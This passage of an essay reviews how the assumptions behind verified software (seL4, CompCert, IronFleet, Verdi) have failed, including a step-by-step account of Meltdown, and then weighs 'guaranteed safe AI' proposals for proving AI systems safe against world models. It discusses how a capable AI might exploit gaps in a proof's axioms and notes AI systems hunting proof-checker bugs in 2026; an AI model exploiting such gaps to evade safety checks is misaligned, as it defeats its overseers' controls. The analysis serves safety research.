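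The proof took about 20 person-years and was 200,000 lines long. Before it began in earnest, student projects and a version for another type of processor had exposed 16 defects in the code. The proof exposed 144 more, many of them simple mistakes. For instance, the interrupt controller returns 255 when no interrupt is waiting, but one line of code checked for 0.

The group left several things unproved in 2009, and seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* gives a more recent list.

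| Assumption in 2009 | Where it stands in the later list |
|---|---|
| The C compiler translates the kernel correctly | No longer needed on some processors, where a tool checks the compiled code |
| The assembly code is correct | Still assumed, for about 340 lines on ARM processors |
| The hardware works as its model predicts | Still assumed |
| The kernel manages the processor's caches and address tables correctly | Still assumed |
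| The 1,200 lines that start the kernel are correct | Still assumed |

The later list also includes devices that write to memory without going through the processor. A faulty network card of this kind could overwrite the kernel, so the proof covers only machines where such devices are absent or work correctly. For one technical point about how the kernel reads its own memory, the list includes the caveat that "you have to trust us that we got all necessary conditions".

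The group later proved confidentiality too, meaning that a program cannot read data without permission. That proof needs one more assumption, that the hardware model includes every channel through which information can leak. In the list, the group writes of this assumption, "We know this not to be the case," since the model leaves out timing.

### What Meltdown and Spectre broke

A processor keeps recently used data in a small, fast memory called a cache. Reading from the cache takes a few nanoseconds, while reading from main memory can take a hundred. A program can therefore time its own reads to infer something about what other programs have read. Sison (2026), in *Where are we with Time Protection?*, points out that Spectre extracts secrets this way.

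Modern processors also work ahead. They run instructions before they know whether they should, and throw away the results if the answer turns out to be no. But they do not put the cache back as it was. In January 2018 researchers disclosed two ways to exploit this. Meltdown works roughly as follows:

1. A program tries to read a byte of the kernel's memory. The processor will refuse, but for a moment it passes the byte on to the program's next instructions.
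2. Those instructions use the byte to choose one of 256 slots in the program's own memory, and read that slot. If the byte is 83, slot 83 goes into the cache.
3. The processor refuses the original read and discards the results, but slot 83 stays in the cache.
4. The program times a read of every slot. Slot 83 is the fast one, so the secret byte was 83.

In Spectre, the attacker instead gets the victim's code to make the forbidden read. In one version, the attacker trains the processor to predict that a number will pass a safety check, then supplies a number that fails it.

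Neither attack changes any data it should not. On the vulnerable chips, every instruction still finished with the result given in the manual, so the attacks did not affect seL4's proofs that the code matches its specification and that programs cannot alter data without permission. The assumption that the hardware works as modelled also held, because the model describes the results of instructions but not how long they take. The assumption behind the confidentiality proof failed. That theorem is still true of the channels in the model, but a password can also leak through channels the model leaves out.

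Klein and colleagues proved that the kernel's memory appears in the address space of every program running on seL4. This common design made the kernel simpler and faster, and the processor's permission check was supposed to keep programs from accessing that memory. Meltdown depends on this design because a program can only try to read memory in its own address space. The 2009 proof was for an ARM11 chip, and Meltdown mainly affected Intel processors. The same C code could therefore be much less safe on a different chip, even though the assumption "the hardware works correctly" is worded the same for both.

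The timing problem was known before Spectre was disclosed. Ten months earlier, in March 2017, *HYDRA*, a design for a security system built on seL4, listed the absence of timing side channels among the kernel's assumptions. Gernot Heiser, who leads seL4's design, said in a later talk that people had known of such channels for decades but had largely ignored the danger outside military systems. In *Time Protection*, he called them a first-order security concern after Spectre. Publishing the assumption helped people see at once which theorem was in doubt, but it had persuaded few of them to act beforehand.

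Heiser's group proposed that the kernel divide some caches among programs and clear others when switching between programs, so that programs don't share them. A prototype worked with little loss of speed, but Heiser, Murray and Klein report in *Towards Provable Timing-Channel Prevention* that current processors don't give the kernel enough control. They want chip makers to promise more about what affects timing, which would turn a false axiom into one that chip makers are responsible for keeping true. The work stopped when a grant ran out, and it restarted in 2025, according to *Time Protection*, the project's news page at Trustworthy Systems.

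### Random programs against a verified compiler

CompCert is a C compiler with a correctness proof written in the proof assistant Coq. The proof establishes that if CompCert compiles a program, and the program does nothing that C leaves undefined, the compiled code behaves as the source code does.

Compilers are easy to test against one another because the same program should give the same result whichever one compiles it. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, built a tool called Csmith that writes random C programs, each of which ends by printing a checksum of its variables. They compiled each program with several compilers and ran the results. If one version printed a different checksum from the rest, they suspected its compiler. The hard part was writing programs with only one correct meaning. The C standard has 191 kinds of undefined behaviour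 and another 52 cases where the compiler may choose, so a carelessly written program can give different results under two correct compilers.

In three years they reported more than 325 bugs in 11 compilers, including 202 in LLVM and 79 in GCC, the two main free compilers. Every compiler crashed on some valid programs and silently mistranslated others, CompCert included. One short function that CompCert got wrong returns the answer to this question:

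−1 ≤ (1 and x)

In C the bracket equals either 0 or 1, so the comparison is true and the function should return 1. The version compiled by CompCert returned 0, because it compared the numbers as if neither could be negative, which turns −1 into about 4.3 billion. This bug and five like it were in CompCert's unverified front end, which turns the program's text into the form that the proof covers. CompCert's main developer responded by extending the proof to cover number conversions like the one applied to −1.

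Two more bugs came from the formal description of the PowerPC processor. CompCert produced an instruction containing the number −44,432, but the instruction has only 16 bits for that number, so it can't be lower than −32,768. The description left out this limit, so the proof was about an instruction that no PowerPC chip has. The developers had assumed that the assembler, which runs next, would reject numbers that were too big, and it did reject this one.

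Yang and colleagues then tested a newer version of CompCert for about six years of processor time and found no case where it produced wrong code. CompCert's proof covers the middle stages, which rearrange a program to make it faster, and CompCert was the only compiler in which they found no errors in those stages.

This is impressive, but Csmith's programs contained no text strings, floating-point numbers, recursion or dynamically allocated memory, so the tests could not have found bugs that need any of these. Comparing compilers also can't expose a mistake they all make, though this is probably less serious, since Yang and colleagues never saw even two unrelated compilers give the same wrong answer. Csmith also avoids undefined behaviour, so its results provide little evidence about how CompCert treats the many real programs that contain some, and CompCert's theorem doesn't cover those programs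 either.

### Sixteen bugs in three verified systems

Large online services keep copies of their data on several computers, which must stay in agreement even when one crashes or a message is lost. The protocols for this are notoriously hard to get right. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) examined three research prototypes, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, whose developers had verified the protocol code. They read the code and documentation, fed the systems scrambled network traffic and disk errors, and checked whether a bug in one system also occurred in the others. Over more than eight months, they found 16 bugs.

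| System | Code connecting it to the network and disk | Specification | Verification tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| IronFleet | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Verdi | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Chapar | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 11 | 2 | 3 |

The connecting code, called the shim layer, is usually only a few hundred lines long. The proof depends on assumptions about how this code behaves, and in Verdi and Chapar those assumptions were often false. Verdi's code was written as if a client's whole request would arrive in one piece, and the server crashed when only part of it had come. The cryptographers who analysed SSH had made the same simplification. Verdi also saved a snapshot of its data after every 1,000 events, but it erased the old snapshot before the new one was safely on disk, so a crash in between lost both.

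Chapar's algorithm assumes a reliable network, but its developers connected it to one that may drop or repeat messages. If an old update arrived twice, the repeat could overwrite a newer one, and a user could then see a reply without the message it answered. Chapar's developers responded that the guarantee holds if the network behaves as the proof requires. That is correct, but the network they used did not meet that condition, so, as with the braking robot, the guarantee did not apply to the real system.

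Another Verdi bug came from code that a tool had generated from a verified function. The function calls itself once for each missing log entry. It always finishes in Coq's mathematics, which has no memory limit, but on a real machine it ran out of memory when one server had fallen more than 500,000 requests behind. The recovering server could then crash the others one after another, bringing down the whole service.

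Fonseca and colleagues exposed a gap in IronFleet's specification by changing seven lines of code so that the server no longer ignored repeated requests. The altered program still passed verification, even though a request to add 1 to a counter could now add 2 or more. The developers confirmed that the specification allowed this, but said they already knew and did not consider it a bug. The original server handled repeated requests correctly, so the gap had harmed no one, but a user who read "verified" would probably have expected the proof to cover that behavior.

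The worst tool bug let any program pass verification, even one that asserted something false. Mismatched files in IronFleet's package made its prover crash on startup. A second program, which read the prover's output, stopped at a line reporting zero errors and never reached the line reporting the crash. Programs therefore passed without any proof, an extreme case of what De Millo and colleagues had worried about in 1979, that people would trust the word "VERIFIED" without reading the proof.

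Fonseca and colleagues searched specifically for bugs in the protocols and found none. They also sampled a year of bug reports from four widely used unverified systems, and 12 of the 555 bugs were in the protocols. They warn against comparing the totals, since the unverified systems have far more features and users. In a message to a system safety mailing list, *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Jones (2017) objected that the useful comparison is with systems checked by other methods for the same money. He was right that we can't tell from the study whether the proofs were worth their cost, but it is much better evidence about where to look for the remaining bugs.

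The study left out operating systems, hardware and the core of the proof tools, so it could not have detected errors in them. Fonseca and colleagues also could not tell how many bugs they had missed. They built tests for the connecting code, specifications and tools that automatically catch 13 of the 16 bugs. They designed these tests after finding the bugs, so the tests might do worse on a new system. However, such tests take very little work compared with a proof.

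### Reading CompCert's trusted base

*The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (Monniaux and Boulmé, 2022), published eleven years after the Csmith study, reviews everything that CompCert's theorem depends on. It draws on the code and bug-fix history of the official compiler and two extended versions. None of the bugs it discusses was in a verified part.

Most of the errors were at the end of compilation, where unverified code turns CompCert's internal instructions into text for the assembler. In one extended version of CompCert, this code printed the instruction "nand" as "and", which gives the opposite answer for every bit. Programs rarely need "nand", so nobody noticed until random testing exposed the error. On four types of processor, the code for copying a block of memory could confuse two registers (small stores inside the processor), and CompCert then produced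 a wrong program without warning.

They also describe errors in the specification of the processors. Some of CompCert's instructions stand for a short sequence of real ones, which may overwrite a register. The specification is supposed to list those registers, but for three types of processor the list was incomplete. This apparently did no harm, because CompCert never kept anything important in the missing registers. But a developer could have added an optimisation that kept something important there, proved it correct, and shipped a compiler that produced wrong code. For example, many compilers save time by leaving a function's return address in its register if the function calls no others. On two of the affected types of processor, adding this optimisation could have stopped a function from returning to its caller.

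CompCert also assumes that a request for memory always succeeds, which is false of every real computer. In theory, a verified optimisation could use this assumption to delete a programmer's check for running out of memory, though Monniaux and Boulmé know of no optimisation that does.

Combining two verified systems adds the assumption that their proofs are compatible. Monniaux and Boulmé quote Heiser as objecting to compiling seL4 with CompCert because the two proofs use different logics and nobody can be certain that they make the same assumptions about C. If those assumptions differ, the combined system could be wrong even though both theorems are true. Heiser preferred to compile seL4 with GCC and check the output.

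Monniaux and Boulmé relied mostly on reading and on bugs that people had already fixed, so they could not have detected an error that looks right on the page and that nobody had run into. They also didn't recheck the proof. Coq has had about one critical bug a year, but they think it very unlikely that anyone would hit one by accident and unknowingly prove a false theorem about a compiler. This argument is sensible for accidents but weaker against anyone who looks for such bugs on purpose, as AI systems did in 2026.

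They found no bugs caused by the axioms that connect Coq to outside code or by the tool that translates Coq into an executable program, although academics give both a lot of attention. They suggest that proof assistant experts tend to work on what interests them, and that dull tests of the printing code would improve reliability more.

### A drone that withstood its attackers

All these researchers were looking for bugs and found some. DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran the HACMS programme to find out whether verified software could withstand attackers trying to take control of it. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) reports that at the start of the programme, professional hackers known as the Red Team had six weeks with several vehicles, their documentation and their source code, and found serious weaknesses in every vehicle. They could connect to a small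 quadcopter in flight, make it ignore its operator, crash the operator's computer and fly the quadcopter themselves.

Researchers then rebuilt most of the quadcopter's software, about 80,000 lines, using a new operating system called eChronos and a programming language that rules out common memory errors. They proved that an attacker could not corrupt the software's memory, that it would drop any message that was malformed or lacked the right credentials, and that every proper message it received would eventually reach the motor controller. The Red Team got another six weeks, again with all the source code, and failed to break in. One DARPA expert called the quadcopter probably "the most secure UAV on the planet".

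This is better evidence than a bug count, since the Red Team could attack any part of the system they could reach by radio, including the unverified code. But the rules excluded physical access and attacks on the hardware, so the test couldn't have detected a false axiom about either. Jamming the radio would still have worked, because the theorem covers only messages that arrive. It is also hard to say how much the proofs helped. The original quadcopter had no security at all, and rejecting messages without credentials would have helped a great deal even without proofs. Fisher and colleagues, who include DARPA managers, had no quadcopter with the same new design but only ordinary testing to compare it with.

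### Testing the description of a processor

A proof about compiled code needs an axiom for each processor instruction, such as "this one adds two registers and changes nothing else". These axioms traditionally come from the manufacturer's manual, which has thousands of pages of prose and informal code. Someone verifying a compiler reads the manual, writes down what it seems to mean, and may overlook a register that an instruction changes.

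Alastair Reid, then at the chip designer Arm, worked on a better source. Arm's manual already described each instruction with a few lines of code meant for human readers. Reid and colleagues made that code precise enough for a computer to run, so that the specification could act as a slow imitation of the chip. Arm also had a large collection of test programs for checking new processors. Each one sets up some values, runs a few instructions and compares the outcome with the right answer. The method is then simple:

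1. Run a test program on the specification, as if it were a chip.
2. If the answer is wrong, find out whether the mistake is in the specification, in the test or in the software that runs the specification, and fix it.
3. Run the same test on the real processor design.

If the specification and the chip both pass, they agree on that case. The axiom then has the kind of support that a skid test gives to an axiom about brakes. Monniaux and Boulmé mention a formal description of Arm's processors, written in the Sail language, that researchers have tested against Arm's suite, and they think similar checks should be the priority for CompCert. Its incomplete lists of registers would have been easy to catch by putting a known number in every register, running the sequence of instructions, and seeing which numbers had changed. CompCert can't simply adopt the Sail description, because its own model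 of the processor is more abstract. Adopting it also wouldn't help with the rules for how separately compiled pieces of a program call each other.

Such tests can't cover every input, so chip designers deliberately choose awkward cases, such as adding one to the largest number. A harder problem is that the tests check only what the specification describes. A chip with the Meltdown flaw could pass them all, because it gives the right answers but leaks secret data through how long its operations take.

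### Which axioms failed most often

The most common failures were in assumptions about what the verified code was connected to. Of the 16 bugs that Fonseca and colleagues found, 11 involved the network, the disk or the limits of memory. Most of the bugs that Monniaux and Boulmé describe occurred where CompCert's output passes to the assembler and the processor. The six wrong answers that Csmith got from the original CompCert arose where the compiler reads the programmer's source code. Among the five layers of axioms, these failures belong to the hardware and compiler or to the outside world.

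Specifications failed less often. The tools around the proof checkers failed three times in IronFleet, and nobody in these studies traced a wrong result to the logic or to a checker's core. That ranking partly reflects where people looked. Fonseca and colleagues excluded the core on purpose, and testing with random C programs is a poor way to find a flaw in Coq. A server crash is also much easier to notice than an omission in a specification.

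Counting bugs also ignores how serious each one is. A programmer can fix a misprinted instruction in an afternoon, and everyone gets the correction with the next release. The false axiom about timing counts as one failure, but it was false on a large share of the world's computers, and nobody could fix the chips already in them. In 2025 and 2026, researchers found false axioms in libcrux, a library of verified cryptographic code, where a single error can also affect many users.

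## 2016 to 2026: guaranteed safe AI and the dispute over its world models

For the kernel, compiler and quadcopter, researchers proved theorems about software. A theorem that an AI system never hurts anyone also needs axioms about the people, traffic and weather around it, and there is no manual that specifies how those behave. Since 2016 a growing group of researchers has argued that such theorems are possible, and most of the dispute is about where the axioms would come from.

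### From verified AI to provably safe systems

Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2016), in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, started from how engineers verify a chip or a device driver. A verifier takes a model of the system, a model of its environment and a property to prove. It reports whether the property holds and, if it doesn't, usually gives a counterexample, a sequence of events that breaks the property.

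They named the environment as the first of five challenges. A device driver exchanges a fixed set of signals with its surroundings, so an engineer can let the environment send any of them in any order. This model includes behaviour that can't really happen, but a proof that succeeds under it also covers everything that can. In rush-hour traffic, it may be impossible even to list the variables that matter, and a model that allows everything makes the verifier report crashes that could never occur. For example, if the model lets parked cars jump sideways, the verifier will find that no vehicle can safely drive past one. *VERIFAI* (2019), which describes a toolkit for analysing such systems, adds that designers may know little about which people and robots will be nearby, let alone what they intend.

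Seshia and colleagues suggested finding the weakest assumptions about the environment that are enough for the proof, preferably ones the system can check while it runs. They also suggested specifying the behavior of the whole vehicle instead of its parts. Nobody can formally define what a pedestrian looks like to a camera, but "keep at least this far from any object while moving" is easy to write down. The proof still needs an axiom about how often the camera misses someone. Jeannette Wing's *Trustworthy AI* (2020) likewise recommends including the environment in the statement to be proved, so that everyone can see what the proof assumes about it.

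Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, were far more ambitious. They claimed that people can precisely model physical, digital and social systems, and they proposed hardware that would act only after a proof checker had accepted a proof that the action was safe. A laboratory machine would need such a proof before making a strand of DNA, and a drone would need one before taking off. An AI could write the code and the proof, but not the checker. They expected AI to become very good at finding proofs, and it has, so the axioms are now a bigger obstacle than the proofs.

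Tegmark and Omohundro also argued that this is probably the only way to control very capable AI:

1. Kurt Gödel proved that any statement true in every model of some axioms has a proof from those axioms. (This is his completeness theorem, which is separate from his result about consistency.)
2. So if a safety property has no proof, it fails in some model.
3. So there must be a way to violate it, and a sufficiently powerful AI may find that way.

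Step 3 doesn't follow in general. A "model" here is any possible world in which the axioms hold, and the real world is only one of these. Mitsch and colleagues couldn't prove their robot safe without an upper limit on its reaction time, because the other axioms allowed a robot that never reacts. The real robot may still react in time. A missing proof can mean that the system is dangerous, or just that the axioms leave out a true fact. Step 3 does follow for a digital circuit if the axioms describe it completely, because the circuit can do whatever that description allows.

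A proof is also less reassuring than they suggest when they write that, however intelligent an AI is, "it can't do what is provably impossible". A proof shows only that something is impossible if the axioms hold. Spectre, for example, could leak data despite seL4's confidentiality proof, because the model behind that proof left out timing.

### The 2024 definition

Dalrymple and colleagues, a group of 17 that included Seshia, Tegmark, Omohundro and Wing, brought these ideas together in 2024. They define a guaranteed safe AI system as one with a quantitative safety guarantee that comes from a world model, a specification and a verifier. These have to meet three conditions:

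- The specification encodes how much risk society accepts, ideally after collective deliberation.
- The verifier gives a quantitative guarantee that the system meets the specification, relative to the world model. This can be a proof, an upper limit on the probability of harm, or an estimate that gets closer to the truth with more computation.
- The world model covers every future effect that matters to the specification, and where feasible it errs on the side of including too much.

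In the formal version, a policy is a rule that chooses each action based on everything the system has observed and done so far. The world model takes a state and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next. For the braking robot, the action "brake" might return one distribution for each level of grip between 1 and 2 m/s². The specification gives every pair of policy and world model a score between 0 and 1. For the robot, this could be the lowest chance of stopping in time across all those levels of grip. The verifier computes or estimates the score, and the system qualifies if the result falls in an acceptable range.

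This definition answers the common objection that AI models are too big to verify. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a software-testing library with about a million users, argues that even a small model, with a few billion parameters, is far too big for verification tools. That is a good reason not to attempt proofs about the network itself, but the definition doesn't require them. The verifier can treat the AI as a black box and check each plan or design it produces before anyone acts on it.

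The condition that the world model covers every relevant effect is much harder to meet. No verifier can test it, since a verifier works only from the model. The radar model at Thule would have failed this condition because it left out the moon, but nobody could have discovered the omission by studying the model.

### Six levels of world model

Dalrymple and colleagues rank kinds of world models by how much safety each would provide if people succeeded in building it. Their list includes causal models, which predict the effects of interventions such as closing a road.

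| Level | World model | What someone has to believe |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None, so the assumptions are implicit in the training data and the design | Conditions in use will resemble those in training and testing |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | The simulator is right about whatever the AI decides to try |
| 2 | A trained system that generates causal models, which people test against models they already trust | It does as well on questions that nobody has modelled |
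| 3 | Causal models that human experts have fully audited | The experts' theories are right, and they noticed what the models leave out |
| 4 | Models that someone has proved to be sound simplifications of the laws of physics | The laws hold in these conditions, and people know enough about the starting state |
| 5 | None, because the specification holds in every possible world | The specification is worth having, and the hardware runs the program as written |

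Without a world model, evidence of safety has to come from experience. If an automated car drives a million miles without trouble, it probably fails less than once in a million miles, provided the conditions stay the same. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that human drivers may become more aggressive once they are used to automated cars, in which case the million miles would be a poor guide to future safety.

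A trained simulator can predict such changes. But in *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey of 163 works, Yu warns that accurate predictions do not establish safety. Small errors can spread from the simulator into the AI's decisions, and planning makes this worse. Suppose a simulator judges 999 of 1,000 possible plans correctly but rates one disastrous plan as the best. An AI that searches all 1,000 will always choose the disastrous one.

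People can read a program but not a trained simulator. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest having language models write world models as programs, which experts then audit. *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (2026) takes a similar approach and argues that people can check whether such a model is coherent rather than infer it. It also notes that "running a world is safe only if the worlds do not lie." But an expert reading the program can spot a wrong equation much more easily than a missing one.

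The simplifications of physics at level 4 have to be sound, meaning that they allow everything the detailed laws allow. Suppose the space in front of a wall is divided into strips one metre deep, and a robot moves at most 20 centimetres per step. A robot 1.1 metres from the wall can reach the nearest strip in one step, but a robot 1.9 metres away can't. To be sound, a model that records only the strip must therefore allow a robot in the second strip either to stay there or to enter the nearest one. But the model then also allows the robot to enter a new strip at every step, which is five times faster than it can really move, so a sound model can include the impossible crashes that troubled Seshia and colleagues.

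Few models of this kind exist for anything complicated. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists them as a research goal and says they "remain challenging to construct".

A specification that holds in every possible world needs no axioms about the surroundings, but it can't guarantee much. An engineer might prove that the robot's program never sends the command to accelerate while the distance sensor reads less than a metre. The theorem holds even if the sensor is broken, but the robot may then hit the wall. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that without a world model, people can verify how outputs relate to inputs but not what those outputs lead to.

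One system can combine several levels, such as a strict model of its sensors and a looser model of the people around it. If the safety theorem depends on both models, it is no more trustworthy than the looser one.

### Modelling people as a set of possible behaviours

Dalrymple and colleagues expect that many world models will have to include people. A highly accurate model of human behaviour would be as capable as a human-level AI, and they doubt that anyone could make it easy to interpret. They therefore suggest that the world model should list a set of possible actions for each person, without assigning probabilities to them. The verifier then has to show that the specification holds for every action in the set. Infra-Bayesian agents treat Knightian uncertainty in the same way.

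The mathematician Jobst Heitzig also favours this approach. Replying to Omohundro's *Request for areas of confusion about AI safety and formal physics* (2024), a message to a mailing list on guaranteed safe AI, he doubted that probabilities suit human behaviour and thought it natural to plan for the worst case when talking about guarantees.

How much the safety requirement restricts the system depends on how much the set contains. Suppose a robot moving at 2 m/s takes 0.1 seconds to react and then brakes at 2 m/s². It travels 1.2 metres in the 1.1 seconds it takes to stop. It needs a gap of 1.2 metres plus the farthest a person might move towards it in that time.

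| What the person might do | Distance in 1.1 seconds | Gap the robot needs |
|---|---|---|
| Stand still | 0 m | 1.2 m |
| Walk at up to 1.5 m/s | 1.65 m | 2.85 m |
| Run at up to 5 m/s | 5.5 m | 6.7 m |

A robot that has to keep 6.7 metres away from everyone won't be much use in a hospital corridor. Even that distance isn't enough to satisfy a specification that forbids all contact, since someone could walk into the robot after it has stopped. The designer has to either leave such people out of the set or weaken the specification to passive safety, which requires only that the robot is standing still when contact occurs.

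The method works for robots and cars, though with drawbacks, because there is a limit to how fast people can move. It works much less well for a chatbot, because there is no similar limit on what a reader might do with an answer. Even a bread recipe might reach someone with a severe allergy. If the set of possible behaviors includes everything that readers might do, almost no answer passes, but if it includes only what sensible readers would do, the guarantee doesn't cover the people most likely to come to harm.

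### What the error bound requires

Some critics think that the world is too chaotic for any model to be accurate enough. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a guarantee can take the model's errors into account, and give a simple example. Suppose the specification covers n steps and the world model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step. If someone proves that the system is safe in the model, then

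chance that the system is really safe for n steps ≥ (1 − ε)ⁿ

The model is right at the first step with a probability of at least 1 − ε. If it has been right at every step so far, it is right at the next with at least the same probability, so it is right at all of the first n steps with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. The theorem applies as long as the model has been right at every step. With ε = 0.0001 and n = 1,000, the bound is 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.90.

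This reasoning holds only if ε limits the chance of an error at each step given that the model has been right so far. If ε is only the overall chance of an error at each step, it's possible that no run has more than one error, and the bound drops to 1 − nε. For 1,000 steps this hardly matters, since the two formulas give 0.905 and 0.900. For 10,000 steps they give 0.37 and 0.

A robot that makes ten decisions a second takes 1,000 steps in 100 seconds. After an hour, the first formula's lower bound on the probability of safety is below 3%. The robot may well be much safer than that, because many errors in the model do no harm, but the proof no longer shows it. Guaranteeing a 99.9% chance of safety for a year, or about 315 million steps, would require an ε of about 3 in a trillion.

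One way to get such a number is to run the system and count how often the model's predictions are wrong. If people find no errors in 3/ε steps, they can be about 95% confident that the error rate is below ε. For ε = 0.0001, that takes 30,000 steps, or 50 minutes. For 3 in a trillion, it takes about 3,000 years. Even the 50-minute test may be weak evidence, because the calculation assumes that the steps are independent. If the robot spends all 50 minutes on one dry floor, the test is closer to a single observation than to 30,000.

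A value for ε can also come from comparing the model with a more detailed one. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) points to research in which AI systems learn simplified models with measurable error. Tegmark and Omohundro list a similar problem among their open challenges, that of limiting the error from treating a physical machine as a computation. Such results could make ε very small, but they measure the distance between two models, so somebody still has to show that the more detailed model fits the world.

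Engineers often use simulations without a proven limit on their error. Google DeepMind trained a table-tennis robot in a simulation that imitates the bat's soft rubber with a few extra springs. The robot beat some amateur players, which is good evidence that the simulation is adequate for table tennis, but nobody has proved a limit on its error.

The value of ε also has to hold for the actions the AI chooses, which may be very different from the actions people tested. Dalrymple and colleagues criticise ordinary safety tests on these grounds. They say such tests rely on the assumption that test inputs resemble real ones, and they warn that powerful AI will probably create situations without precedent. An ε that comes from testing relies on the same assumption, so the formula is most useful for working out how good a world model would need to be.

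Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest certifying a system for a limited time and verifying it again before it continues, which makes each proof easier. But renewing a 100-second certificate all day doesn't lower the day's total risk unless people also compare the model with new observations, as runtime monitors do.

### Physics as a set of axioms

The laws of physics seem the best source of a more detailed model that fits the world, since they are the most thoroughly tested statements anyone has about it. Critics have long doubted that these laws can support a safety proof. Roman Yampolskiy's *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel warning that such a proof might become irrelevant "when physics next gets revised".

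Dalrymple and colleagues answer that the best current theories appear to be completely accurate in some conditions. Nobody knows how gravity works at the smallest scales, for instance, but this makes no difference to today's AI systems. The specification can also require the system to stay in conditions where the theories hold. This is a good answer to Goertzel, because engineers who had relied on Newton's theory of gravity didn't need to rebuild their bridges when Einstein replaced it.

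In 2024 critics raised the more serious objection that biology and society have no complete set of rules and that, even if they did, nobody could measure the starting state in enough detail. To predict exactly what a new virus will do to someone, a scientist might have to simulate the person. In 2022 researchers at the University of Illinois simulated 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell, but a human body has tens of trillions of more complicated cells.

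Omohundro thought that much of this scepticism came from misunderstanding how engineers combine fundamental physics with experiments. People can often prove a limit without predicting the details. A weight on a spring, for example, has the energy

E = ½mv² + ½kx²

where m is its mass, v its speed, k the stiffness of the spring and x the distance from the resting point. The energy never increases unless something outside adds to it, and ½mv² can't be negative, so x can never exceed √(2E/k). If k is 200 newtons per metre and the energy starts at no more than 1 joule, the weight will never move more than 10 centimetres from its resting point. Nobody has to know where it started or simulate a single swing.

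This answers the objection for machines, where engineers can measure an upper limit on the energy, but not for bodies or societies, because nobody knows a simple quantity that stays constant as long as a person is healthy. Dalrymple and colleagues concede part of this in a footnote. They write that even perfect physics would not reveal whether a molecule is toxic, because that depends on facts about human cells that people have to learn from data.

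The other reply is that engineers can choose what to build. Tegmark and Omohundro want people to build machines for which a safety proof exists, instead of trying to prove existing machines safe. DNA synthesis shows how much this helps. Hatfield-Dodds objected that proving a sequence safe for humans would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology, since scientists don't know what much of the material in human cells does. But a synthesizer could refuse any sequence that lacks a digital signature from a biosafety board. Its designers would then have to prove only that it makes nothing without a signature. They would need axioms about the signature scheme and about tampering with the machine, but no theory of the human body.

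This reply succeeds, but it changes the theorem. The proof no longer shows that the DNA is harmless, so people have to trust the board's judgement on that. In 2025 defenders of guaranteed safe AI suggested a test that would depend less on such judgements. It would reject any virus whose proteins might let it into human cells. They accepted that this would also block some useful gene therapies. The test is a sensible precaution, but it would let through a virus that destroys crops.

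Dalrymple and colleagues also compare AI with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and better theory later cut the rate to below 0.4%. The comparison supports their view that theory can make engineering much safer, but the rules for bridges work for engineers who want the bridge to stand. Someone who wanted it to fall could probably follow every rule and still hide a weakness, and a proof that the design follows the rules would not expose it. If a capable AI might have harmful aims, the axioms have to withstand a designer looking for gaps in them.

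### Has the problem only moved?

Hatfield-Dodds's main objection, which applies to the whole plan, is that someone who proves an AI safe relative to a world model still has to convince everyone that the model matches reality, so "you haven't actually solved the problem, you've just moved it around a bit". Hatfield-Dodds would rather people spent the time listing the dangers and asking directly whether each one is real. Heitzig made the same point more gently, writing that because all models are somewhat wrong, it is unclear what a guarantee about a model guarantees.

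Dalrymple and colleagues rightly reply that every method of making AI safe depends on beliefs about the world that may be false, and that a world model at least makes those beliefs explicit. A company that releases a chatbot after months of testing assumes that its testers tried the same sorts of things the public will, but it may never write this assumption down, which makes it much harder for regulators to challenge.

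But an explicit assumption can still be false. Before Spectre, seL4's list of assumptions already included the absence of timing channels, and few people acted on it. The reply shows that guaranteed safe AI is no worse than other methods in this respect, but not that its guarantees are strong enough for a system that could kill millions of people. Moving the problem into a model helps when the model is easier to check than the AI, as with a braking robot, whose model has a few numbers that people can measure. It may not help with an AI that gives economic advice, because a model of the economy could be harder to check than the advice.

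Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that an AI can threaten humanity only if it can carry out complicated plans reliably, and that if it can, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This argument is weaker than it looks because an AI could cause harm with a single plan that works, correcting its mistakes along the way, while a safety proof has to cover everything the AI might do. The AI's knowledge may also be in a form that no human can audit, which would make it of little use for a proof that people are supposed to trust.

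### Whether anyone can specify harm

Even a perfect world model would not settle which outcomes count as harm. Philosophers have tried many times to define harm, but *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022) finds that they have not agreed on a definition. Dalrymple and colleagues sketch a causal definition like that paper's. It gives each outcome a value from 0 to 1 and sets a default value for what people would normally expect. Under this definition, an event causes harm if it leads to an outcome valued below the default and a different event would have led to a better one.

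Suppose a robot carrying medicine stops for a child and arrives ten minutes late, so the patient's outcome has a value of 0.7 instead of 0.8. By stopping, the robot harmed the patient if the default is 0.8, but not if it is 0.6. The definition doesn't specify which default is right, so somebody has to choose it, and that choice is another axiom. The 17 authors call their definition a starting point and say that applying it to a complex world model would be a challenge, "to put it mildly".

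Even with a good definition of harm, an AI system can still cause harm if its world model is wrong. *Counterfactual harm* (2022) acknowledges that this applies to the systems it proposes, which avoid harm by reasoning about what would otherwise have happened.

Young (2025), in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, argues that any specification of harm must be incomplete. The argument uses entropy, which measures in bits how uncertain something is, and mutual information, which measures how much of that uncertainty one thing removes about another. If O is what really counts as harm and I is the specification, Young's theorem is

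I(O; I) < H(O)

where H(O) is the entropy of O and I(O; I) is the mutual information. In other words, the specification never contains everything there is to know about harm. Young derives this from a standard theorem about information and from the axiom that harm is external to the specification.

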